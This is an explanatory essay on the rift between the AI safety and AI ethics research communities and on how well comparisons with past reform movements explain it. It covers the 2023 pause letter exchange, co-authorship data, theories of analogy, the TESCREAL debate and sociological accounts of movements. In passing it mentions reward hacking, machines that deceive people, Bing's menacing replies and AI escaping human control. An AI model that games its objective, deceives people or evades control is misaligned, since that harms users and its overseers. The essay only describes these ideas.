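# Limits of reform-movement analogies for the AI safety–ethics divide

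## What is the AI safety–ethics divide, and which older rifts is it compared with?

The AI safety–ethics divide is a rift between two research communities that both study how artificial intelligence (AI) can hurt people. *AI safety* is concerned mainly with AI systems that escape human control or cause catastrophe, and *AI ethics* mainly with fairness, accountability and the harm AI does to people now. Outsiders have some reason to see the two as being on the same side, since both think companies develop AI too carelessly and both want stronger rules. But their members have quarrelled in public for years. Commentators trying to make sense of this have compared it with older quarrels, such as those among environmentalists and suffragists, though how much those cases explain depends on how closely they resemble this one.

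### The two communities

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces AI safety to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that people might lose control of a machine far more intelligent than they are. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a group of machine-learning researchers turned that worry into an engineering agenda. One of their five problems, *scalable oversight*, is how people can supervise an AI system when its work is too complex for them to check. Safety researchers mostly study such problems by experimenting on models. They build benchmarks, look inside neural networks for the mechanism behind an answer, and do *red-teaming*, which means provoking a model to see how it fails.

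AI ethics draws on critical theory, applied ethics and science and technology studies, the study of how societies and technologies shape each other. In the Vox article *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers*, Piper (2022) describes a typical case, in which a system refuses women the credit card limit it would grant identically qualified men. An ethics researcher would ask how that pattern got into the data, who is legally answerable for it, and perhaps whether a lender should use such a system at all. Answering these questions takes audits of products already on the market, as well as legal and sociological work that has no counterpart in most safety research.

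The two groups would also tend to explain the same failure differently. A safety researcher would usually say that the system has the wrong objective, while an ethics researcher would more likely say that it has absorbed the inequalities of the society that built it, and that a better objective alone won't fix that.

Ethics researchers have their own conferences, chiefly FAccT (Fairness, Accountability and Transparency) and AIES (AI, Ethics and Society). Safety researchers publish at the big machine-learning conferences, such as NeurIPS and ICLR, and on web forums like LessWrong. The two groups overlap more in where they work. Piper found teams of both kinds in universities and at major AI labs, though fewer labs had one working on *alignment*, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Many writers also use "alignment" as another name for AI safety. By late 2025, according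 to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, safety advocates often held jobs at the leading AI companies, in government or at think tanks. Ethics researchers also work at independent institutes, the best known of which is the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). The computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded it after her contested exit from Google, where she had co-led the AI ethics team.

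Roytburg and Miller tried to measure how separate the two communities are. They gathered 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, filtered them with lists of safety and ethics terms and then with a language model, and kept 6,442. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety terms, 2,959 only ethics terms, and 609 both. They then mapped co-authorship, leaving out people with a single paper. About 83% of the links joined authors in the same category, and 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two sides.

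Of the 4,564 authors in the map, 51% counted as mixed, which is hard to reconcile with two isolated communities. But one paper with a term from the other list was enough to make someone mixed, so that figure surely overstates how many people work in both fields. There are probably two real clusters, with many researchers who have at least used some of the other side's vocabulary.

### How the quarrel became public

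On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the labs would not do so quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. More than 30,000 people eventually signed.

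The drafters had cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the biases and environmental costs of large language models by Gebru, the linguists Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major, and Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google's ethics team. All four objected. In *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege" that some people do not have. On 31 March the four published a joint reply, DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, which argued that the harms that mattered were already here and came from the people and corporations deploying the systems. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* quotes their list: exploited workers and "massive data theft", a flood of synthetic media, and power concentrated in a few hands.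 They also criticised *longtermism*, the view that people in the far future deserve as much moral weight as people alive today. The headline of one news report, *Ethicists fire back at ‘AI Pause’ letter*, included the charge that the letter "ignores the actual harms".

The two documents have more in common than their tone suggests. The pause letter's signatories worried about propaganda and lost jobs as well as loss of control, and they asked for watermarks on synthetic media, outside audits and legal liability for harm. The four ethics researchers asked for transparency and accountability, and accepted some of the letter's proposals. They rejected the talk of "powerful digital minds", which they called hype, and the idea that society must adapt to whatever a few companies decide to build. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that people should take both short-term and long-term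 risks seriously. This did not address the objection of his critics, who thought that talk of the long-term risk was itself doing damage. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) quotes the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan making this *distraction claim*, that attention to future AI catastrophe takes attention and money from present harm.

In a second document, released on 30 May, signatories declared in one sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) reprints the sentence. Goudarzi (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, put the number of signatories at more than 350. They included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google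 DeepMind. Semafor had noted that the heads of the largest AI companies had not signed the March letter. Two of them signed the May statement, which warned about their own product but requested no specific action from them. That August, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna replied in *Scientific American* that the real threat was wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography.

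### Two camps, or many?

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) argue in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* that the two camps these exchanges made it easy to talk about are a false binary. They compare the stereotype of each camp with what people in the debate have written. People disagree about whether recent AI is a real advance, whether companies gain from talk of extinction, how dangerous open release of models is, and much else. Many hold combinations of views that fit neither stereotype. Others belong to neither group, including security specialists, open-source developers, regulators, and "accelerationists" who want AI to advance faster. The divide does not follow party politics either, since both left and right include people who take the loss-of-control risk seriously and people who dismiss it.

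Bristow and colleagues acknowledge that real differences remain. In their account, the root disagreement is over how likely AI systems are to slip out of control. Safety researchers generally expect that continued progress will make such systems possible, while ethics researchers generally put the chance near zero for the foreseeable future. People who think the danger is imaginary will see money spent on it as wasted, and may start to doubt the good faith of those who ask for it. The two groups also differ in values. Safety work tends towards the utilitarian aim of protecting the greatest number of people, including future people, whereas ethics researchers give priority to those who already carry the heaviest burdens.

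Their paper argues from examples and is not a survey, so it can't establish how many people hold the in-between positions. It is also compatible with the co-authorship data, because opinions can vary along a dozen lines while people still mostly write papers with colleagues from their own conferences. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* adds a third group to the "doomsayers" and "reformers", the "warriors", who talk about national security and competition with China. AI safety is also divided internally. Tegmark, quoted in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, sees its members splitting into two camps, one of which wants to race to superintelligence "safely".

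Anyone who compares AI safety and AI ethics to the two sides of an older split assumes that they are two distinct sides.

### The comparisons and who draws them

People who draw on history in this debate usually have one of two aims, which readers easily mix up. Some want to explain how AI safety and AI ethics treat each other, and others want to advise critics of AI on how to fight AI companies.

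The most quoted comparison for the relation between AI safety and AI ethics is a joke. In November 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, told a student club that the two communities "despise each other", like the People's Front of Judea and the Judean People's Front. In Monty Python's film *Life of Brian*, these are tiny anti-Roman groups, nearly identical in name and aim, that hate each other most. Aaronson was five months into a job on AI safety at OpenAI, and he wanted to warn newcomers that the two terms, which sound like synonyms, belong to hostile groups. The joke describes the hostility well but not the disagreement. By Aaronson's own account, one side worries about biased or misused AI and the other about AI killing everyone, and the Judean fronts have no such difference between them.

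In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) describes a further problem, that the hostility is lopsided. He had expected each side to be telling the other to be quiet, but found that such calls came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. He names some exceptions, including a snide remark from Yudkowsky. Häggström places himself mostly on the safety side and relied on his own reading and conversations, so his finding is weaker evidence than a count would be.

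In *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers*, Piper contrasted the AI divide with climate science, remarking that researchers who study present-day warming don't tend to condemn colleagues who study its later effects. She concluded that the AI battle "doesn't have to exist". According to notes on the magazine article *Can Humanity Survive AI*, people worried about extinction often make a similar argument by asking whether work on the long-term harm of climate change distracts from its harm today.

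Erik Hoel, a writer with a doctorate in neuroscience, also invoked climate, but to argue for activism. His *I am Bing, and I am evil* appeared in The Intrinsic Perspective in early 2023, after Microsoft's new chatbot had sent users menacing replies. He argued that someone who understood global warming in 1970 should have turned to activism instead of waiting for a foolproof plan. He therefore urged AI safety advocates to copy climate activists, whose effective methods he summed up as "panic, lobbying, and outrage". He compared the safety advocates' polite requests to AI companies with politely asking Exxon to stop drilling. His opponents are Microsoft and OpenAI, and AI ethics researchers play no part in his argument.

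Several campaigners whom Transformer interviewed draw comparisons of this second kind. Felix De Simone of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, draws the lesson from climate campaigning that nobody should let an industry set the narrative. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK prefers the comparison with the British campaign against slavery, because it turned the public against a trade that much of the economy depended on. The blogger Scott Alexander makes the same kind of comparison when he likens AI companies to fossil-fuel companies. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest, comes closest to joining the two purposes. She says climate groups can use very different tactics because they agree on slowing and reversing global heating, and she wonders whether the safety and ethics groups could ever agree on one goal.

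Hoel could be right about how to pressure companies even if safety and ethics were nothing like two wings of the climate movement. Every protest outside an AI company could also fail without showing that Piper is wrong about how researchers should treat each other.

Transformer brings in women's suffrage for its confrontational wing, as a precedent for activists who break the law, which is a matter of tactics and not of safety against ethics. No prominent essay seems to work out feminism or animal protection as a parallel at all. They invite the comparison because, like the other movements, they had allies who fell out over what came first or how far to go:

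- **Women's suffrage:** American suffragists split in 1869 over the Fifteenth Amendment, which barred states from denying the vote by race but not by sex, and kept two rival national associations until 1890.
- **Environmentalism:** In the early twentieth century conservationists, who wanted managed use of forests and rivers, fought preservationists, who wanted wild land left alone, over a dam in Yosemite National Park.
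- **Animal protection:** Welfare reformers want people to treat the animals they use better, while abolitionists want people to stop using animals.
- **Feminism:** From the late 1970s feminists divided over pornography, which some wanted the law to restrict and others defended against censorship.

The suffrage case was a *schism*, in which one organization or movement splits in two. Roytburg and Miller also use that word for the AI divide, though Bender, in a text that OODA Loop reposted, calls it ahistorical.

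Any of these comparisons may still fail because of a *disanalogy*, a difference between two cases that weakens a conclusion carried from one to the other. Three look serious. First, the older quarrels mostly took place inside mass movements, whose strength lies in the number of people who join, march, strike, pay or vote, whereas AI safety and AI ethics are mainly research communities, whose members compete for posts, grants, publication and influence over policy. Second, suffragists could point to women already barred by law from voting, whereas the catastrophe that AI safety researchers fear most lies in the future, and their critics doubt that it will come. The third is industry dependence, meaning reliance on AI companies, or on wealth made from them, for salaries, grants, computing power or access to models. Aaronson was working for OpenAI when he made his joke, and Mitchell was working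 for the AI company Hugging Face when she objected to the pause letter.

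## When does a past case support a conclusion about a new one?

A difference between two cases weakens an argument from one to the other only if it bears on the conclusion. Every older rift differs from the AI one in many ways, but most of these differences, such as the fact that the suffragists travelled by train, don't matter. Philosophers of science and historians have both tried to work out which differences matter, and their advice is similar.

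### How philosophers test an analogy

Philosophers call the familiar case the *source* and the new one the *target*. Someone who argues by analogy notes that the two share some features and infers that they share another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives the example of the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid, who noted in 1785 that other planets circle the sun and turn on an axis as the Earth does, and that several have moons. He thought it "not unreasonable" that they had inhabitants too.

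In 1966 the British philosopher Mary Hesse set out arguments by analogy as tables with two columns, one for each case. The usual terms for the parts of the table go back to the economist John Maynard Keynes. The *positive analogy* is the features both cases share, the *negative analogy* is the known differences, and the *neutral analogy* is the features of the past case that nobody has yet confirmed or ruled out in the new one. The conclusion one hopes to draw starts out in the neutral analogy. For example, the two American suffrage associations reunited 21 years after they split. Nobody knows whether AI safety and AI ethics will reconcile, so anyone who expects them to by analogy has to show that the known similarities justify it.

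Counting the likenesses between a past case and a new one doesn't show whether the first supports a conclusion about the second. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", said of swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of one colour often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect congruent line segments to do so. A likeness can even count against the conclusion. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which gives some reason to think that simple life could exist on Mars. Mars today resembles Antarctica more closely than Mars did 3.5 billion years ago, when it was probably warmer. But cold makes life harder, so the argument is weaker for Mars today than for early Mars.

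Hesse required a causal connection between the shared features and the inferred one. She also ruled out analogies in which the target lacks something essential to the source. For example, physicists had modelled heat on the flow of fluids, and she thought the analogy became unacceptable once they discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved. But she did not define "essential", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that what counts as essential depends on what one is trying to infer.

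Paul Bartha's 2010 account of analogy, among the most detailed, sets two requirements. The first, *prior association*, is a clear connection in the past case between the shared features and the outcome. The second, *potential for generalization*, is that no critical difference stops the same connection from holding in the new case. Bartha also accepts connections that are not causal, such as a mathematical proof or a strong correlation. In history the connection is usually causal, so the shared features must be among the causes of the outcome. If two reform movements both had quarrelsome leaders and rival newspapers, those similarities support a prediction about one movement only if the leaders or newspapers helped cause the outcome in the other.

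In *The Material Theory of Induction*, the philosopher John Norton calls Bartha's account the best developed he has found, but he doubts that any general scheme can separate good analogies from bad. He thinks only facts about the particular case can justify the inference. Galileo saw shadows on the moon that behaved like the shadows of mountains on Earth, and he inferred that the moon has mountains. He was right to do so because light and shadow work the same way in both places. The moon also has low areas that look like seas, but they hold no water. Counting the likenesses between the Earth and the moon would not have shown an astronomer that it was sound to infer mountains but not seas.

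### How historians test one

Historians took up this question because politicians use analogies whether or not anyone has checked them. In 1986 the Harvard scholars Richard Neustadt and Ernest May published *Thinking in Time*, a guide for officials. According to a review that year in The New York Review of Books, they wanted decision makers to separate what they knew from what was unclear and what they presumed, and only then to list likenesses and differences. The Belfer Center's *Applied History Manifesto* describes May's version of the exercise, in which the decision maker writes the analogy at the top of a sheet of paper and lists similarities in one column and differences in another. May's version advises anyone who can't find at least three of each to consult a historian.

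A list of likenesses and differences can still mislead if it compares the cases at the wrong moment. In 1965 McGeorge Bundy, President Johnson's national security adviser, wrote a memo on whether France's war in Vietnam was a useful analogy for the American one. He found almost no likenesses and many differences. France had half a million troops in the field, an unstable government and an unpopular war, while Johnson had few troops there and had just won an election. But Bundy was describing France in 1954, on the verge of defeat. As the reviewer remarks, he could have looked at France in 1950 or 1951, before it had committed those troops, and asked whether America might look like the France of 1954 by 1968. The rift between AI safety and AI ethics became widely visible only in the 2020s, so the fair comparison is with the early years of an older rift.

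In *Histories That Matter*, Colvin and Fourie (2026), economic historians worried about policy, ask for more than Neustadt and May's two columns. They treat an analogy as a hypothesis to test, and they want anyone who uses a past case to state the mechanism that is supposed to carry over, consider rival analogies, and be open about uncertainty. The mechanism they ask for is close to Bartha's prior association.

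### Four uses of one comparison

What the mechanism has to be depends on what the comparison is for. Norton reports that Bartha already distinguishes analogies that predict from analogies that explain. In arguments about rifts, people also use comparisons to recommend remedies and to assign blame, and each use needs its own kind of support:

- To explain why a rift arose, one needs a cause of the older rift that is also at work in the new one.
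- To predict a rift's course, one needs to know what kept the older one going or ended it, which may have had little to do with how it began.
- To recommend a remedy, one has to show that it worked in the older case, that the conditions it relied on still hold, and that the people it is meant for want the same result.
- To assign blame, one has to compare what people knew and what else they could have done.

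A case can therefore be useful for one purpose but not for another. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy's advisers compared a surprise American air strike on Cuba with Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor. *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024) describes this as a moral analogy that helped turn Kennedy against the strike. The comparison was reasonable as a judgement on attacking without warning, but it would have been worthless as a forecast of what would follow, because Japan had not bombed the ally of a nuclear power.

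A past case can support one recommendation more strongly than another. President Truman had the 1930s in mind when he sent troops to South Korea in June 1950, after the North invaded. Neustadt and May supported that decision because the League of Nations had failed in the 1930s to repel invaders and restore the earlier borders. Truman then ordered his forces into North Korea, which the comparison with the 1930s gave him no reason to do. China entered the war and drove them back to the 38th parallel, near where the fighting had begun.

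The same caution applies to Piper's remark that climate scientists who study present warming don't condemn those who study its later effects. This is good evidence that two such groups can get along. But it offers AI researchers a remedy only if they know why climate scientists get along and can create the same conditions in their own field.

### Six features to compare

To keep the comparisons between rifts consistent, it helps to describe every case by the same features. Six seem most likely to have shaped how a rift began and what became of it:

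1. *Common origin.* Did the two sides begin as one group or grow up apart? Former colleagues have something to split, and perhaps something to go back to.
2. *Who takes part and what they contribute.* A movement of marchers and dues-payers can use tactics that a few thousand specialists can't.
3. *What is disputed.* The sides may disagree about whether there is a wrong at all, about which wrong to tackle first, or about the means. People who differ only over priority can divide up the work, but that won't satisfy someone who thinks the other side's problem is imaginary.
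4. *Timing and proof of the harm.* Has the harm already happened, and can a sceptic check it?
5. *Source of money and jobs.* Who pays each side, and does either side criticize its own paymaster?
6. *Shared opponent.* Do both sides face the same adversary, and do they care more about beating it than about their quarrel?

The list leaves out leaders' personalities, which surely mattered in many rifts but are hard to compare across a century. Which of the six matter most depends on how the analogy is used. Origin and the subject of the dispute matter most for explaining why a rift began. Predictions depend more on money and opponents, because these can change while the rift goes on. Choosing a remedy depends mainly on who takes part. Proof of the harm matters most for assigning blame, because it limits what people could have known.

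### A worked example: the "fossil fuel community"

Scott Alexander's comparison between AI and fossil fuels shows how much depends on these choices. In his 2022 Astral Codex Ten essay *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, he imagined oil companies and environmentalists as one "fossil fuel community". Exxon and Shell would do "fossil fuel capabilities", Greenpeace and the Sierra Club would do "fossil fuel safety", and they would all go to the same parties. The climate campaigner Greta Thunberg might tire of protesting and become a coal baron.

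Alexander's point is that this absurd picture really does describe AI. Two of the biggest AI safety teams at the time were at DeepMind and OpenAI, which were also the two biggest developers. The oil companies therefore stand for AI developers, and the environmentalists for AI safety researchers. AI ethics has no place in the comparison. The closest group in the essay is the "algorithmic fairness proponents", who come up later as people safety advocates might have to bring into a coalition to slow AI, along with trade unions, conservatives who distrust technology, and civil libertarians. Anyone who cites the comparison as an account of the rift between AI safety and AI ethics has replaced AI developers with AI ethics.

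Set out by the six features, the two cases look like this:

| Feature | Oil companies and environmentalists | AI developers and AI safety researchers (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Common origin | Separate | Safety advocates helped to start DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Who takes part | Companies on one side, campaigners and their supporters on the other | Mostly researchers, some of whom move between the two |
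| What is disputed | Whether to go on burning the fuel | How hard it is to make AI safe, and whether to slow down |
| Timing and proof of harm | Under way and measurable | In the future and contested |
| Money and jobs | Mostly separate | Developers employ many safety researchers |
| Shared opponent | None | Less careful companies, and China |

Hardly any of the rows match. Environmentalists fight oil companies, whereas safety researchers, many of whom think AI could end the world, get on well with the companies building it. Alexander uses the comparison to look for what might explain this difference, not to predict anything.

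Alexander's explanation is partly historical. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence. The press introduced OpenAI as a company that would keep AI from destroying the world, and safety researchers who left OpenAI started Anthropic. Alexander also argues that a campaign to shame developers would hurt those most capable of feeling shame and hand the lead to companies that care less. Safety researchers could also lose their funding and access to the newest models, and AI researchers in general might come to see them the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists.

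That is also why he rejects the remedy the comparison seems to recommend, treating AI companies as Greenpeace treats Exxon. His case rests mainly on the claim about the race. He illustrates it with a choice between OpenAI reaching superintelligence in 2040 and Facebook reaching it in 2044, dates he admits he made up. He concedes that with a thirty-year delay, safety research might advance enough to change the answer. He also thinks that OpenAI's creation probably started a race with DeepMind, which is a problem for anyone who trusts safety-minded founders to prevent one.

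*The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a reply from AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, offers the simpler explanation that safety researchers and developers want the same thing. Both hope for a technological utopia and think artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that could match people at almost any intellectual task, is the best way to reach it. They differ mainly over how hard it will be to give such a system human values. Oil companies and most environmentalists have no comparable shared belief that fossil fuels are the best route to abundant energy.

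The reply then divides environmentalists into three kinds. De-growth environmentalists reject abundant energy as a goal. Alternative-energy environmentalists want it from sources such as solar or nuclear power. Clean-fossil-fuel environmentalists accept coal, oil and gas and try to make them less harmful, for instance by making pipelines safer or capturing carbon. AI Impacts puts safety researchers in this last group, whose members might well go to the oil industry's parties. Comparing safety researchers with this smaller group removes much of Alexander's mismatch, though he and AI Impacts are describing the same researchers. The reply gives no survey evidence for the shared belief, and many safety researchers would probably object to the word "utopia". But the reply explains better than the race does why people move so easily between safety work and building AI.

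AI Impacts would like more AI researchers of the alternative-energy kind, who pursue goals such as curing disease directly instead of building AGI first. It does not say where AI ethics belongs. Its test is whether people think that humanity's problems are mostly technological and that AGI is the best way to solve them. *Stochastic Parrots* would presumably reject both claims, but it doesn't fit the alternative-energy group either, because it mainly criticizes what companies do to people now, not the route to a better future.

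## Are AI safety and AI ethics two wings of one movement?

The word "schism" fits the American suffragists' split of 1869, but Emily Bender thinks it is the wrong word for the AI divide. In *Talking about a ‘schism’ is ahistorical*, a blog post from July 2023, she argued that AI safety and AI ethics were never a single whole that could split. Scholars had spent years studying the harm that automated systems do, while the fear of all-powerful machines came from other people with other interests. In her view, journalists who asked her about the schism were assuming a shared past that the two don't have.

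Bender has reason to deny that AI ethics is related to AI safety, because she is on the ethics side of the dispute and thinks the problem that concerns the safety side is a fantasy. But her claim is about who worked with whom and when, which anyone can check.

### Separate roots

AI safety began with people outside mainstream AI research. Yudkowsky started what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, when few computer scientists took his subject seriously, and Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, brought it a large readership with *Superintelligence* in 2014. Oxford was also an early home of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. As Frazier recounts in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* (2024), effective altruists started with philanthropy and came to worry about threats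 to humanity's long-term survival. Many people in AI safety came to the field through effective altruism.

Roytburg and Miller trace several of the problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* to earlier philosophical ideas. "Negative side effects" goes back to Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that is told to make paperclips and uses up the world doing so. "Reward hacking", in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted, goes back to Yudkowsky's scenarios of machines that deceive people. Scalable oversight began as the problem of supervising a superintelligence. Much of the discussion took place outside journals and universities, in what Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes as the researchers' own intellectual ecosystem.

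AI ethics drew on scholars who had been criticizing technology for decades. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) links the field's rise to when algorithmic systems in everyday use began to cause visible, documented harm. In a famous example from 2018, Gebru and the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph, and found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. FAccT and AIES both held their first meetings that year.

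All of this supports Bender, but a few facts fit less well. FAccT grew out of workshops on fairness that began in 2014 at NeurIPS, where safety researchers also present, so both communities were recruiting from the same discipline at about the same time. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute published the 23 Asilomar principles, which included privacy and widely shared benefits as well as strict control of AI systems that improve themselves. AIES accepted papers on alignment in its early years. The two communities therefore had contact and perhaps the beginnings of a common field, but they never had a joint organization that one side could leave, so Bender seems to be right about the word.

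Some philosophers would unite the two by definition. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the Safety Conception, on which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm caused by AI systems. Work on biased lending software would then be AI safety too. They admit that people in AI safety don't usually use the term this way, since many define the field by catastrophes from future systems or treat it as a branch of safety engineering. They think those definitions are a mistake because they make it harder to judge each project on its merits. But the Safety Conception is a proposal about how people should use a term, and ethics researchers who don't want to be grouped with AI safety researchers are unlikely to adopt it. A shared label also wouldn't by itself get anyone to cooperate.

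### The quarrel over AI safety's ancestry

Bender denies that AI safety is a sibling of AI ethics. In a 2024 paper, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres go further and apply one label, TESCREAL, to both AI safety and the companies racing to build AGI. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, a set of overlapping movements whose members mostly expect technology to transform the human condition.

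Gebru and Torres begin their argument with eugenics, the attempt to improve the human stock by controlling who is born. They distinguish a first wave, in the early twentieth century, from a second that looked to genetic technology, and they place transhumanism in the second. They then trace people, ideas and money from one movement to the next, up to the founders and funders of the leading AI companies. On DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* page, they conclude that the eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and they say this movement uses the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

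According to Häggström, Torres concludes that nobody should trust the safety researchers who now call for a slowdown, because they share their origins with the accelerationists. Torres expects them to join the race to superintelligence once they think alignment is solved, and regards that project as colonial in any case.

Häggström used to find this pairing absurd but now grants that there is something in it. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the extinction statement of May 2023 and kept racing. Until about 2022, safety researchers treated talk of slowing AI as close to taboo because they feared looking like Luddites. But Häggström calls the search for discreditable ancestors "grievance archaeology", and he accuses Gebru and Torres of misusing a quotation from Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton had said that the prospect of AI replacing humanity was a more serious threat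 than bias and discrimination, but according to Häggström, they left out his addition that bias and discrimination were happening now and needed urgent attention.

Häggström points out that people have paired AI ethics, AI safety and accelerationism in all three possible ways. Torres pairs safety with accelerationism. Häggström pairs safety with ethics, because both want caution. The organizers of a public debate in June 2023 paired ethics with accelerationism. The accelerationist Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Häggström counts as an AI ethicist, argued against Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark that the existential risk from AI was not real.

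The writer Ozy Brennan raises a similar doubt about the acronym in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, noting that it covers both Yudkowsky, who wants an indefinite halt to AI research, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI built as fast as possible. The label is therefore not much help in predicting what either will do.

Gebru and Torres make a stronger case about the ties between AI safety advocates and AI companies than about the advocates' aims. Safety advocates did help start the leading AI companies, as Scott Alexander also recounts. But to conclude from this history that today's safety researchers are untrustworthy, one has to show that it still governs what they do, and the growing number who want to stop the companies is evidence against that. The history also makes it harder to describe the divide between AI safety and AI ethics as a schism, because if AI safety ever broke away from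 anyone, it was from the people who build AI.

### Do they make up a movement?

Groups with separate origins can form one movement. The committee that launched the British campaign against the slave trade in 1787, for example, brought Quakers together with Anglicans. Whether AI safety and AI ethics have also formed one movement depends on what counts as a movement, which sociologists define in several ways.

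In 1992 the sociologist Mario Diani compared his colleagues' definitions of a social movement and drew out what they shared. He defined a movement as a network of informal interactions among people, groups or organizations who are engaged in a political or cultural conflict and share a collective identity. Together, AI safety and AI ethics fail at least the last condition, because hardly anyone identifies with both and many people in each take some pride in not belonging to the other. AI safety alone fits the definition better, since its web forums, reading groups and links to effective altruism have given it an informal network and a strong sense of who belongs. Even so, it has no formal membership, and Frazier found its boundaries hard to draw, comparing it to a lump of play-doh that takes the shape of whoever held it last.

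The historian and sociologist Charles Tilly described a movement as a sustained campaign of claims on those in power. Its supporters use familiar tactics such as meetings, petitions and marches, and make public displays of worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Both AI communities can show worthiness, since professors and prizewinners sign their letters. AI ethics can also show commitment, as when thousands of Google employees and outside academics signed a letter protesting Gebru's exit from the company. But the two communities lack unity, as their public exchange over the pause letter showed.

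Numbers are the weakest point for both. About 1,100 people worked full-time at AI safety organizations in 2025, up from an estimated 400 in 2022. Some 600 of them worked on technical research and 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. These figures are rough because they add up guesses about the staff of 115 organizations. They leave out academics who work on safety outside these organizations, and they include the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which many people would put on the ethics side. The field is growing fast, though. Organizers of AI safety training fellowships expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish them in 2026.

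Nobody seems to have made a similar headcount for AI ethics, so publications have to serve as a proxy. Of the 20,690 authors in the papers that Roytburg and Miller collected, 9,634 had used only safety terms, 7,264 only ethics terms, and 3,792 both. These figures suggest research communities of similar size, but they overstate both, because a student who once co-wrote a relevant paper counts as much as someone who has worked only on that topic for ten years. Even with this overcounting, both are tiny compared with a mass movement such as American women's suffrage, whose main association claimed about two million members by 1917. Street protests over AI exist, but most of the people counted here take no part in them.

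In the 1970s, the sociologists John McCarthy and Mayer Zald argued that a movement can exist without members. They described *professional movement organizations*, which have full-time leaders, few or no ordinary members, and money that comes mostly from outside the group they speak for. This fits much of the AI case fairly well. Safety organizations speak for people who are not yet born, among others, and ethics institutes often speak for workers or minorities who didn't appoint them. McCarthy and Zald also thought that organizations with similar goals form something like an industry, in which they compete for supporters and money and try to look different from one another. This theory is the best support for calling AI safety and AI ethics two wings of one movement, because it predicts that allies will compete. But the two would still need to share broadly the same goal. "Make AI companies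 more careful" might qualify, but it is vague enough to include many people who work at those companies.

Scott Frickel and Neil Gross had scholars in mind when they set out their theory of *scientific/intellectual movements* in 2005. Such a movement is a collective effort to pursue a research programme in the face of resistance from other scientists or intellectuals. Frickel and Gross expected one to do well when:

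- respected researchers are unhappy with how their field works;
- jobs and money are available;
- there are places, such as workshops and graduate programmes, where recruits can meet;
- its leaders describe the programme in terms that appeal to the people they want to recruit.

AI safety and AI ethics both fit this description closely. AI safety had to overcome the view that its subject was science fiction, and *Concrete Problems* helped by describing it in the language of machine learning. AI ethics had to persuade engineers that fairness was a technical matter. Frickel and Gross also held that such movements don't last, because they either fail or succeed and become ordinary fields with their own conferences and posts. On this view, AI safety and AI ethics are two movements inside the same discipline, at about the same stage, and each is established enough to manage without the other.

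The last candidate, the *epistemic community*, comes from the political scientist Peter Haas. He meant a network of professionals with recognized expertise on a policy question who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues applied the idea to AI safety in a 2024 paper, which the computer science bibliography dblp lists in the same issue of the journal *First Monday* as Gebru and Torres's. They studied four activities that hold the community together: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. In a passage that Frazier quotes, they argue that the community will keep shaping the debate about AI because its members have dispersed across industry, academia and policy organizations.

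Ahmed and her colleagues did not examine AI ethics in the same way, so their work can't show whether the two communities differ in kind. It's also unclear whether AI safety meets Haas's condition of recognized expertise, since AI ethics researchers are among those who refuse to recognize it. The two communities together clearly fail his test, because they disagree about what counts as good evidence and about how likely AI systems are to escape human control, which is a belief about causes.

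### How far apart are they?

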